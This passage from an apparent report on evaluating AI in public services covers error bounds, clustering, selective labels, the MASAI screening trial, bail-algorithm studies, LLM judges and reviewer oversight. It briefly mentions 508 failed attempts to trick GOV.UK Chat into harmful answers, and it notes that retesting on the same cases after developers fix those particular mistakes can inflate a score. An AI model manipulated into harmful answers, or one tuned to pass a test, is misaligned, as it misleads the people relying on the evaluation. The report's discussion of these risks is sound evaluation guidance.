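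If the chance of grave harm in each case is *q*, the chance of no grave harm in *n* cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The largest *q* that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = −2.996, and for small values of *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so *q* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

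After 5,000 clean cases, the error rate could still be 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. At 400,000 claims a year, that would affect 240 people. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, or four people a year, the agency would need 300,000 clean cases, which is nine months of its entire workload, or sixty pilots of 5,000 cases each.

The rule leaves a 5% chance of missing a rate above its limit. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, allows only 2.5%, which raises the limit to about 3.7 ÷ *n*, or 295 people a year for the agency. He also asks how many cases give a 90% chance of seeing a harm at least once. The answer is 229 for a harm that happens once in 100 cases, and about 23,000 for one that happens once in 10,000. A pilot of 5,000 would have only a 39% chance of seeing the rarer harm.

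Small false-positive rates matter a great deal when the AI is looking for something rare. *The First Positive* analyses a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 cases. At the upper limit of 3 in 13,000, a positive result would be right only 1.7% of the time, while at the lower limit of zero it would always be right. A fraud system can have the same problem. Suppose one claim in 10,000 is organised identity fraud, and the AI catches all 40 cases a year. Even if it made no false accusations in a pilot of 5,000 claims, it could accuse 240 honest people a year, and only one accusation in seven would be correct.

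The 240 is an upper limit, though, and treating it as a forecast can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such limits in further calculations to be "conservative" may backfire, and that analysts should use everything they already know. If another agency has run the same AI on 45,000 similar claims without a grave harm, the combined 50,000 cases lower the limit from 240 people to 24. The lower limit holds only if the other agency's claims really were similar and it would have noticed the harm.

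With no earlier evidence, the expected rate depends on the starting assumption. After 5,000 clean cases, two standard ways of representing complete ignorance give about 80 and 40 people a year. An agency that needs one number for its cost calculation should therefore show how the decision changes across that range.

### Small groups

A pilot can be large enough to estimate the overall error rate precisely but too small to do the same for a minority of claimants. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, only about 250 of the AI's 5,000 claims will come from them. If the AI wrongly refuses 4% of those, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 6.4%. At 20,000 claims a year from self-employed people, that is between about 300 and 1,300 wrongful refusals.

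To apply a one-point margin to this group alone, the agency needs the full 4,750 self-employed claims on each side. If it picks claims at random, it would have to run 95,000 through each side to find them. It could avoid this by sending every self-employed claim in the country into the pilot, but only about 4,600 arrive in twelve weeks, and it needs 9,500 across both sides. So either the pilot lasts about six months or the agency accepts a wider margin for the group. A two-point margin needs about 1,200 claims a side, which the agency can collect in twelve weeks.

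*Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells evaluators to explore randomised trials first, and to design them to detect different effects on different groups. Trials shouldn't set a strict pass mark for every possible group, because with ten separate groups and 80% power in each, an AI exactly as good as staff would have only an 11% chance of passing all ten. It makes more sense to set pass marks for only two or three groups, collect enough cases from each, and investigate any odd results in other groups.

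### When 5,000 cases count as fewer

All these calculations treat each case as independent evidence, but repeated faults, like the misread payslips in the previous section, are not independent. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between errors within a cluster. If the 5,000 claims come in clusters of 50 and *r* is only 0.05, they provide about as much evidence as 1,450 independent claims. The interval around a 4% error rate then widens from about ±0.5 percentage points to about ±1.

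Staff results also cluster, because a careless caseworker makes more than one mistake. If 27 caseworkers decide all 5,000 claims in the comparison group and *r* is 0.01, those claims provide only as much information as about 1,760 independent claims. If all 500 caseworkers decide ten each, the equivalent is almost 4,600. Spreading the work like this costs very little.

Clustering weakens the rule of three too, since even 50,000 clean cases give no information about a form that no pilot office uses.

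Checking the results too often gives an inadequate AI more chances to pass by luck. If a manager checks every week for twelve weeks and stops as soon as the AI passes, the risk of passing an AI that is worse by the full margin rises from 5% to almost 20%. The agency can avoid this by fixing the number of checks in advance and making each one stricter, or by using early checks only to stop a dangerous trial. If the developers change the AI after seeing its mistakes, the agency needs to test it on new cases, because a good score on the old ones may only show that the developers fixed those particular mistakes.

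### Planting difficult cases

An agency can test an AI on rare cases without waiting for them to arrive. A police force could write 300 test calls in which the caller hints at violence, and mix them in with the real ones. If the AI catches all 300, the rule of three puts its miss rate on such calls below 1%. If they make up one in 1,000 real calls, the AI would miss fewer than one in every 100,000 calls overall. To show that without test calls, the force would need 300,000 real calls with no misses.

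The saving depends on how often real callers hint at violence and whether their hints resemble the ones written for the test. Planted calls can't show either. The guidance treats "red teaming", in which expert users try to expose a system's weaknesses, as preliminary evidence. That seems right for planted cases too, unless the force can check them against many real ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It used 544 questions in 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The score fell to 85.8% on average when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each.

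The researchers kept a question only if at least one model had failed it, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary work. They also don't show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked the human testers to answer a question sixteen times. The testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people could solve. If their mistakes were random, they would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 21% of the time.

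The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been random, it would have got all sixteen answers right in about 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. It tended to get the same questions wrong every time, so running a claim through such a model again adds little evidence.

Slight changes to a question mattered more. Among the top 12 models, failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing another, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20. But different models often failed the same version. In one family of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one and made few mistakes on the other three. If an agency uses a second model to check the first, both may misread the same document.

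Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, so a pilot with typed claims gives little evidence of how well the system reads photographs of crumpled payslips. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistent score on maths and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. An agency that lowers this setting after the pilot to save money is using a system it hasn't tested.

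### What the GOV.UK Chat pilots measured

GOV.UK Chat is an AI assistant that uses the government's published guidance to answer questions about British public services. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a first pilot on the web, and 641 people asked 2,670 in a four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest.

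The sample size for judging accuracy is the number of answers checked, which is much smaller than the number of questions asked. GDS checked answers using subject experts and automated tools. Its reviewers scored 1,084 answers in the web pilot, and it reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot. If the 90% accuracy figure comes from those 1,338, sampling error alone gives a range of about 88% to 92%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

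The effect of the other 10% of answers on people is harder to judge. GDS marks an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of the answers that failed were partly correct. Others could have led someone to miss a deadline. If one answer in 1,000 caused a missed deadline, a review of 1,338 answers would have a 26% chance of including no such answer.

The pilots also recorded 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving inappropriate or harmful answers, and none worked. The rule of three still allows a success rate of up to one attempt in 170. The true rate may be higher, because attackers learn from their failures and from each other. The app survey had 45 responses, so the 73% who found the assistant useful were probably 33 people, and the true share could be from about 59% to 84%.

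GDS used these results to start offering the assistant to everyone with the app. They are good evidence for that decision, since users can check an answer against the official page and the assistant makes no decisions. They would be weak grounds for closing a call centre, because GDS compared the assistant's scores with those of consumer AI assistants, not with the phone advisers who answer such questions, and some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal details.

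### A trial that did reduce professional work

Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, offers a much better model. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to a process in which AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and decided whom to call back.

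The trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), set out the standard for success and was published three days before the trial began. The trial would succeed if the rate of **interval cancers** was no more than 20% higher with AI. Doctors diagnose these cancers between a clear screening result and the next screening, so they include cancers that the screening missed.

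In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write that they expected 100,000 women to give the trial at least 80% power. They planned a safety check at 80,000 women, when they could stop the trial if the detection rate in the AI group was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000, compared with the usual 5. The rate was 6.1 in the AI group and 5.1 under double reading. Radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the double-reading group (46,345 compared with 83,231).

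The researchers then waited two years to count the interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for those screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.2. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, with the same share of false alarms.

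Even in a trial this large, the AI passed only narrowly, because interval cancers are so rare. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group. If both groups had had 93, the confidence interval would have reached about 1.33 and the AI would have failed. By the formula above, if the AI were exactly as good as double reading and both groups had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, the trial would have needed about 175,000 women in each group. The researchers presumably planned for a higher rate of interval cancers or a better AI.

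Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three main analyses measured breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The evidence also comes from only one reading centre and one AI system, and mostly from experienced radiologists.

Waiting for good evidence also has a drawback, because the software may change in the meantime. Almost five years passed between the trial's first screening and its final results, and by then the software had changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the trial's version with a newer one. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the trial's version, but the two were almost identical for interval cancers. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms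 so that they could test later versions on them. A benefits agency could store its pilot claims for the same purpose once it has established the right answers.

### What doesn't carry over to benefits and courts

MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most mammograms, but not that AI can replace the remaining radiologist, since a radiologist still read every image. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, stressed in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial used AI to support radiologists, not to replace them.

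In the safety analysis, 30,464 women in the AI group had scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. Leaving those images to the AI would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings but put those six diagnoses at risk. Some health services might consider this, but they would need a different trial to justify it.

Most benefit claims have only one caseworker. An agency that closes those posts removes the only human reviewer, a step MASAI did not test. The closest equivalent to MASAI would be a service where two officials must approve each decision and AI replaces one of them.

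A relative margin also needs care outside medicine. If the agency copied the Swedish 20%, wrongful refusals could rise from 4% to 4.8%, which would mean 3,200 more people wrongly refused each year. The Swedish researchers could defend their margin by weighing missed cancers against a shortage of radiologists, but the agency would have to justify the increase on its own grounds.

The outcome measure is the hardest part of a cancer-screening trial to copy. A missed cancer is usually discovered later, and a registry records it whichever group the woman was in. But a wrongly refused claimant may give up without appealing, and a court can observe reoffending only among the people it released. For many rulings, no later event shows whether they were right. A benefits agency can partly make up for this by having experienced staff reinvestigate a random sample of refusals from both groups, including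 those that nobody appealed, without telling them whether the AI or a caseworker made the decision.

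## Testing the AI without the person who was checking it

Most pilots in public services, like the Swedish screening trial, measure results with staff still checking the AI's work. Those results can change sharply when the staff leave.

Suppose the benefits agency's AI wrongly refuses 6% of claims. In the pilot, a caseworker checks every refusal and catches two thirds of the mistakes.

| Who decides | Wrongful refusals by the AI | Caught by reviewers | Reach claimants | People a year |
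|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | – | – | 4% | 16,000 |
| AI, with a caseworker checking each refusal | 6% | 4% | 2% | 8,000 |
| AI alone | 6% | 0% | 6% | 24,000 |

Once the reviewers leave, the agency wrongly refuses 8,000 more people a year than it did before it bought the AI, even though the pilot suggested that the AI would halve wrongful refusals.

The pilot's records can understate how often the AI makes mistakes. Reviewers corrected 4% of claims, so a manager who counts corrections will conclude that the AI makes mistakes as often as caseworkers do. But that count omits the mistakes reviewers missed. To find the AI's true error rate, the agency has to keep its original decisions and have someone re-examine a random sample of the refusals that reviewers let through.

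### Ways to measure the AI by itself

Shadow mode is usually the safest way to start because the AI's decisions have no effect. The agency pays for the software and for re-examining claims on which the AI and the caseworker disagree, to find out which was right. If they disagree on 8% of 5,000 claims and each re-examination takes two hours, that is 800 hours of work. The agency should also re-examine some claims on which they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Re-examining 500 of those brings the total to 1,800 hours, slightly more than one person's working year.

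Testing the AI on finished case files can make it look better than it is. By the time a file is finished, a caseworker may have noticed that a payslip was missing and phoned the claimant to get it. An AI working alone would have to do that itself, so the test should give it the file as it first arrived.

If caseworkers already see the AI's advice, the agency can send a random sample of claims to a second caseworker, who sees neither the advice nor the first decision. These blind second decisions show how much the advice influences people, including when it is wrong. If the agency does the same with some claims decided without advice, it also learns how often two caseworkers disagree anyway. The main drawback is staff time, since 1,000 second decisions at about two hours each would take one caseworker more than a year.

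The second caseworker needs the same information a caseworker would have in ordinary work. In experiments reported in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, people predicted reoffending about as well as algorithms did when both had little information, but the algorithms did better when more was available. Whether the caseworker or the AI does better may therefore depend on whether they are given a one-page summary or the full file.

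To see whether people appeal, apply again or give up after the AI refuses their claim, the agency has to assign claims at random to the AI or to staff and let both sets of decisions take effect. This design is the most likely to cause harm. At the error rates in the table, the AI would wrongly refuse about 100 more claims out of 5,000 than staff would. The agency can limit the harm by reopening every refusal at the end of the trial and paying what it owes.

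Random assignment is unlawful where the law requires a person to decide, even in a trial. It is unethical when there is already good evidence that one group would be treated worse, or when nobody could correct the mistakes, as with wrongful detention.

Consent, which Lat suggests for minor court cases, makes a trial easier to defend. The court should ask for consent first and then assign cases at random, because people who would choose an AI ruling may have simpler cases than people who wouldn't. Even then, the results apply only to people willing to take part.

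Refusing to run trials has a downside too, since courts and agencies go on using untested methods. In Harvard Law Today's *Transforming law into a science*, the law professor Jim Greiner argues that judges and lawyers should rely more on randomised trials and less on anecdote and personal experience.

Where a person has to decide, the agency can instead show staff the AI's recommendation in a random half of cases. Comparing the two halves shows whether the advice improves decisions. If it does, people whose cases are decided without it miss out during the trial. Staff may also learn from the advice and apply the lessons to the other cases, which would make the advice look less useful than it is. The AI never decides a case in such a trial, but the agency can still use the data to find out something about how it would do alone.

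### The outcomes nobody sees

When an American court decides on bail, it has to predict whether a defendant will return for trial and avoid committing crimes in the meantime. The court can see its mistake if someone it releases disappears, but it never finds out whether someone it jailed would have come back. Researchers call this gap in the data **selective labels**, because earlier decisions select which outcomes anyone can observe.

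D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records existed only for loans that officers had approved. They showed who was right when the AI would have rejected one of those loans, but not when it would have approved a loan that an officer rejected. Past data can therefore test an AI only where it is stricter than staff.

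Reinvestigating refusals helps a benefits agency because whether an applicant qualified is a fact about the past, but a court cannot investigate what a jailed person would have done if released.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between New York City judges to get around part of the problem. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 miss their court date. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 miss theirs. The algorithm then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If six of those ten had missed court, the remaining 80 include 12 who missed it, fewer than the strict judge's 15. The records contain every outcome needed for this comparison because the lenient judge released all 90.

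The comparison is fair only if chance largely determines which judge gets which defendant. It also partly tests the lenient judge, who chose the first ten people to jail, while the algorithm chose only the next ten.

To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, the researchers needed the stronger assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But judges can see things the records leave out, such as whether a defendant's family came to court. If judges are right to jail some defendants because of such things, the algorithm will underestimate the risk of releasing them.

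On these assumptions, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could cut crime, which in the New York data mainly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could reduce the number of people jailed by about 42% with no increase in crime. The researchers suggest that judges often treat irrelevant details as informative.

New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, but Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, point out that many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. An algorithm built to predict missed court dates has an advantage over a judge who is also weighing other factors. The economist Ashesh Rambachan, whose later bail study is the subject of Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, concluded that fully replacing judges has "ambiguous effects" that depend on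 the policymaker's goals.

### The bail trial in Dane County

Kleinberg and colleagues' gains came from a simulation, but Dane County, Wisconsin, tested an algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, in real hearings. It scores people on their age, current charge and criminal record. A formula combines the scores with local policy and recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets someone go without paying. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who decide on bail saw this recommendation in a random half of hearings. Researchers followed the cases for two years.

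Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the advice modestly changed decisions but barely changed outcomes. Commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% of people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime when they saw the advice, and to 58% when they didn't. New criminal activity followed in 28% of all cases with advice and 27% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

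Griffin and colleagues give two likely explanations. The scores predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently because of the bail decision. If that is right, commissioners could have made bail decisions at random without changing the crime rate much.

An agency that tests its AI only on final outcomes can be misled. The AI may appear to be "no worse than staff" because the decision barely affects the outcome the agency chose to measure, even though it still matters to someone who has to find $500 for bail.

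*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a county memo (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that from January 2020 the court would receive the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody. The county did this without waiting for the final findings, which came four years later. This was fairly safe because commissioners could still ignore the advice, but it would have been reckless if the county had been replacing them.

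### How the algorithm would have done alone

Greiner, who ran the trial, then worked with the statistician Kosuke Imai and others on a way to compare a commissioner alone, a commissioner with advice and the algorithm alone. Their paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), counts two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature bond who goes on to commit a crime, and demanding cash bail from someone who wouldn't have committed one if released on a signature bond.

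The second kind of mistake can't normally be observed, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate the difference between the two groups without knowing the total in either. Suppose there are 1,000 hearings with advice and 1,000 without. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If commissioners with advice release 590 such people and commissioners without it release 570, those with advice demanded unnecessary bail from about 20 fewer people.

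Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 first arrests. The advice made no significant difference to either kind of error.

The method gives only a range for how the algorithm alone compares with the commissioner. In the 943 hearings without advice, the two disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the algorithm recommended cash bail but the commissioner gave a signature bond, so the records show who was right. In the other 89, the commissioner demanded cash bail but the algorithm would have released the person without it, so the records don't show who was right. In those 89 cases, the algorithm could have made anywhere from 89 fewer errors than the commissioner to 89 more, so the possible difference in the overall error rate spans 19 percentage points. The researchers narrowed this range by also using the hearings with advice.

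Even so, the algorithm would clearly have demanded unnecessary bail considerably more often than the commissioners did. The two didn't differ significantly in how often they released someone who then committed a new crime. Commissioners were clearly better overall only if an unnecessary bail demand counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. In a longer preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put this threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. They tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none that clearly favoured the algorithm.

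Some of this probably reflects how strict the algorithm was rather than how well it judged people. In the hearings where commissioners decided without its advice, the algorithm recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while commissioners demanded it 25% of the time. Recommending bail more often usually means recommending it unnecessarily more often, so the algorithm might have done better with the same scores and a higher cut-off. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges and an algorithm at the same jailing rate.

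The researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, the facts used in the assessment, and it too was harsher than the commissioners. That is poor evidence about today's models, and Llama 3 was given only a dozen facts about each person and nothing from the hearing. The method will remain useful. As D'Amour explains, an AI can decide old cases as if for the first time, which people can't do. A court that keeps its trial records can use them to test each new model, at least within a range.

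The results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration. The method also assumes that defendants don't know whether the commissioner saw the advice, but at one hearing described by PBS Wisconsin, the commissioner said in front of the defendant that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". This would distort the comparison only if it changed the defendant's later behavior, which seems unlikely in most cases.

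Dane County's weak response to advice is fairly typical. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed research on AI in criminal courts and found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. How much judges use advice can also change over time, as it did after Kentucky's bail reform.

### Language models as judges

Unlike a bail algorithm, which only predicts what someone will do, a language model can read the arguments in a case and write a judgment. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had been convicted of aiding atrocities, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes.

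The experiment had four versions. The defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the court, and an earlier ruling supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. Legally, only the ruling was supposed to matter.

GPT-4o decided each version of the case 25 times. When the earlier ruling supported conviction, it upheld the remorseful man's conviction all 25 times and the contemptuous man's 24 times. The judges upheld the contemptuous man's conviction every time but the remorseful man's only 40% of the time. Three judges, who had only an hour, gave reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did.

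Posner and Saran reject the view that GPT-4o did better than the human judges, which would follow if judges are supposed to apply the law whatever they think of the defendant. Law students in a similar experiment decided much as GPT-4o did, so anyone who thinks the AI is a better judge would have to think students are better judges too.

This argument is weaker than Posner and Saran suggest. Experience could make judges better at most of their work and also more willing to bend the law for a defendant they like. But remorse might have been legally relevant to what the commander intended, and judges weren't strictly bound by the earlier ruling. Posner and Saran accept that there may be no objective way to tell who decided better.

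The 100 decisions by GPT-4o are also weaker evidence than 100 independent decisions would be, because they all concern the same dispute and differ only through randomness within one model. The 31 judges were different people, but with about eight for each version, their percentages are very rough. GPT-4o also worked from summaries, because the trial judgment was too long for it to process.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with other models and settings, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which could read the full documents. In 12 of the 14 repeats, the AI decided more like the students than like the judges. In the other two, GPT-4.1 went against the earlier ruling at one randomness setting and followed it at another.

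The wording of the task also affected the results. Sympathy still had no effect on GPT-4o's decisions when it was told that real judges take sympathy into account, but when asked to assess the conviction as a legal scholar rather than a judge, it agreed more often with the conviction of the *remorseful* man. A pilot therefore has to use the same instructions, model and settings as the final system. All the models in these experiments are older than those a court would buy now.

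Posner and Saran conclude that AI might decide low-stakes disputes in which rules apply mechanically, with human judges able to review the results. That seems reasonable, but a single war crimes appeal is weak evidence of how well AI would decide disputes over unpaid invoices. A court considering this would need to test the AI on small claims from its own caseload.

### Why agreement with judges proves little

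Many tests of legal AI measure how often it agrees with courts. Posner and Saran mention research in which GPT-3.5 correctly predicted 78% of outcomes in disputes over fiduciary duties (duties to act in someone else's interest). They also cite a Brazilian study in which AI models predicted the results of federal appeals better than human experts.

A program can predict most of a court's decisions without being able to decide cases correctly. If judges uphold 90% of convictions on appeal, a program that upholds every conviction will agree with them 90% of the time.

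High agreement also leaves the AI's error rate uncertain. Suppose judges get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong, and the AI agrees with them in 90% of cases. If all the disagreements are judges' mistakes, the AI is never wrong. If none of them are, the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, because it repeats all the judges' mistakes and adds as many of its own. Without some other way to find the right answers, the court can't tell where between 0% and 20% the AI's error rate lies.

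An overall score can also hide failures on the cases that matter most. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child welfare agency to compare a language model's reading of case notes with labels written by people. The model showed promise for tracking families' progress towards their goals, but it failed on developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, where staff would most have wanted help.

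An AI's rate of agreement with judges is more informative if the court first measures how often two judges agree with each other. If they agree on 85% of cases, an AI that agrees with them on 85% at least disagrees no more often than another judge would. Blind panels and old cases whose facts later became known, both proposed by Volokh, provide better evidence. The court can also check the parts of a ruling that have definite answers, such as whether the cited law exists and whether the deadline is right. An AI that fails those checks shouldn't be deciding cases, but passing them doesn't show that its rulings are fair.

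### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The benefits example assumed that reviewers catch two thirds of the AI's mistakes and never introduce new ones. Real reviewers may do much worse. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an AI that helped pathologists tell types of liver cancer apart. The pathologists became more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed.

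People can also respond differently to the same kind of advice depending on whom it concerns. The checklist cites an experiment in which judges read descriptions of imaginary defendants. Adding a risk estimate lowered the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for poorer ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. An agency that tests its reviewers should therefore compare how they treat different groups.

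Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of bail judges performed worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it, so human review can improve decisions, but this depends heavily on the reviewer.

One of the better arguments for replacement is that reviewers can add more mistakes than they remove. If 1,000 AI decisions contain 60 mistakes, and reviewers correct 20 of them but wrongly change 30 good decisions, 70 mistakes remain, so the service would improve if those reviewers stopped. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports on an MIT study in which AI alone did better on decision tasks than people working with AI, although the teams did better on creative tasks.

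Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) draws a different conclusion from similar evidence. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Before an agency goes ahead, he wants it to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review that evidence.

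An agency can produce some of this evidence by planting wrong decisions in the reviewers' queue, recording how many they catch, and removing the rest before any letters go out. Airport software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If reviewers catch 200 of 300 planted mistakes, their true catch rate is probably between 61% and 72%. If the AI wrongly refuses 6% of claims, about 1.7% to 2.3% of all claims would still be wrongly refused after review.

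Like the planted police calls described earlier, these mistakes have to resemble real ones. They also can't be too common. An AI that wrongly refuses 6% of 5,000 claims makes 300 mistakes, so planting another 300 would double the number in the queue and might make reviewers unusually alert. Planting 100 would disturb their work less, but the range for the catch rate would widen to between 57% and 76%. The agency should also count how many correct decisions reviewers change, since a reviewer who reversed every decision would catch every planted mistake.

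Telling reviewers what they missed may help them improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points to research in which people who learned the correct answer after each case got better at judging when to rely on AI. If reviewers still miss most planted mistakes after this training, the agency shouldn't count them as a safeguard, whether or not it replaces them.

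## Effects that fade, and how long a trial should run

Reviewers who catch two thirds of the AI's mistakes in the first month of a pilot may catch far fewer by the end of the year. After thousands of correct letters, a caseworker has less reason to open the file and check the next one. The benefits agency's 12-week pilot could end before reviewers start missing more mistakes. It could also end before staff have learned to use the AI well, which would make the AI look worse than it is.

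| Effect | What changes over time | How the AI looks in a short trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty effect | People try a new tool eagerly, then use it less. | Too good |
| Hawthorne effect | People work differently because they know about the study, then go back to normal. | Too good if these people check the AI's work, too bad if they are the comparator |
| Learning | People find out what the tool is good for and how to instruct it. | Too bad |
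| Careless checking | Reviewers trust the AI more and look less closely. | Too good |

Careless checking can wipe out a gain even if the AI doesn't change. In the earlier example, the AI wrongly refused 6% of claims and reviewers caught two thirds of those mistakes, so 2% of claims were still wrongly refused. If reviewers later catch only one third, the rate rises to 4%, and 8,000 more people a year are wrongly refused. Caseworkers without AI also wrongly refuse 4% of claims.

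Even when the AI acts alone, with no reviewers who might get careless or caseworkers who might get better at using it, claimants and fraudsters can learn which answers get a claim approved. A short trial may end before they learn this.

### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

The Hawthorne effect is named after a telephone factory near Chicago where researchers ran experiments between 1924 and 1933. In the most famous ones, they changed the lighting and measured the workers' output. The usual story is that output rose after every change, even when the room got darker, because the workers knew they were being studied.

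The data don't show this. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, analysed the original figures, which people had thought were lost, and called the famous patterns "entirely fictional". According to The Wilson Quarterly (2011), the researchers always changed the lights on a Sunday, when the factory was closed, and measured the effect on Monday. But workers produced more on Mondays even when nobody was studying them.

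Levitt and List did find weaker signs of an effect. In a passage quoted in Organizations and Markets' *The Hawthorne Effect Revisited* (2009), they write that output tended to be higher during experiments. Workers also responded more to changes in light that the experimenters made than to natural ones.

An agency could easily repeat the Monday mistake. If claims pile up every April, when benefit rates change, and the agency switches on its AI in May, decisions will get faster whatever the AI does.

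Other research gives better evidence on whether people behave differently when they know about a study. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, reviewed 19 studies designed to find out, all but one of them in health research. Twelve found a statistically significant effect. Among the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, being studied multiplied the odds of the behaviour by 1.17 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.30. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

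This average is a rough guide at best. In some studies researchers asked people about their health, and in others they watched doctors at work. McCambridge and colleagues doubt that a single "Hawthorne effect" exists. The five randomised trials in the calculation averaged only 1.06, which could be due to chance. Only two studies found effects that lasted more than six months.

Even so, an effect of 1.17 could decide the result of the agency's pilot. If caseworkers in the comparison group took that much more care, their wrongful refusals would fall from 4% to about 3.4%. An AI that wrongly refuses 4%, as staff normally do, would then look almost 0.6 percentage points worse than staff and fail a half-point margin. If reviewers took the extra care instead, they would catch more of the AI's mistakes and make it look better than it will be in ordinary use.

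A comparison group doesn't solve this if its members also know about the trial. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) describe their own trial of posters and pamphlets about flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose both with and without the posters, while public health data showed a fall. The researchers suspected that the trial itself had affected both groups. They noticed only because they had figures from outside the trial. A benefits agency could get such figures from the ordinary records of offices that aren't taking part.

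### How Kentucky's judges went back to old habits

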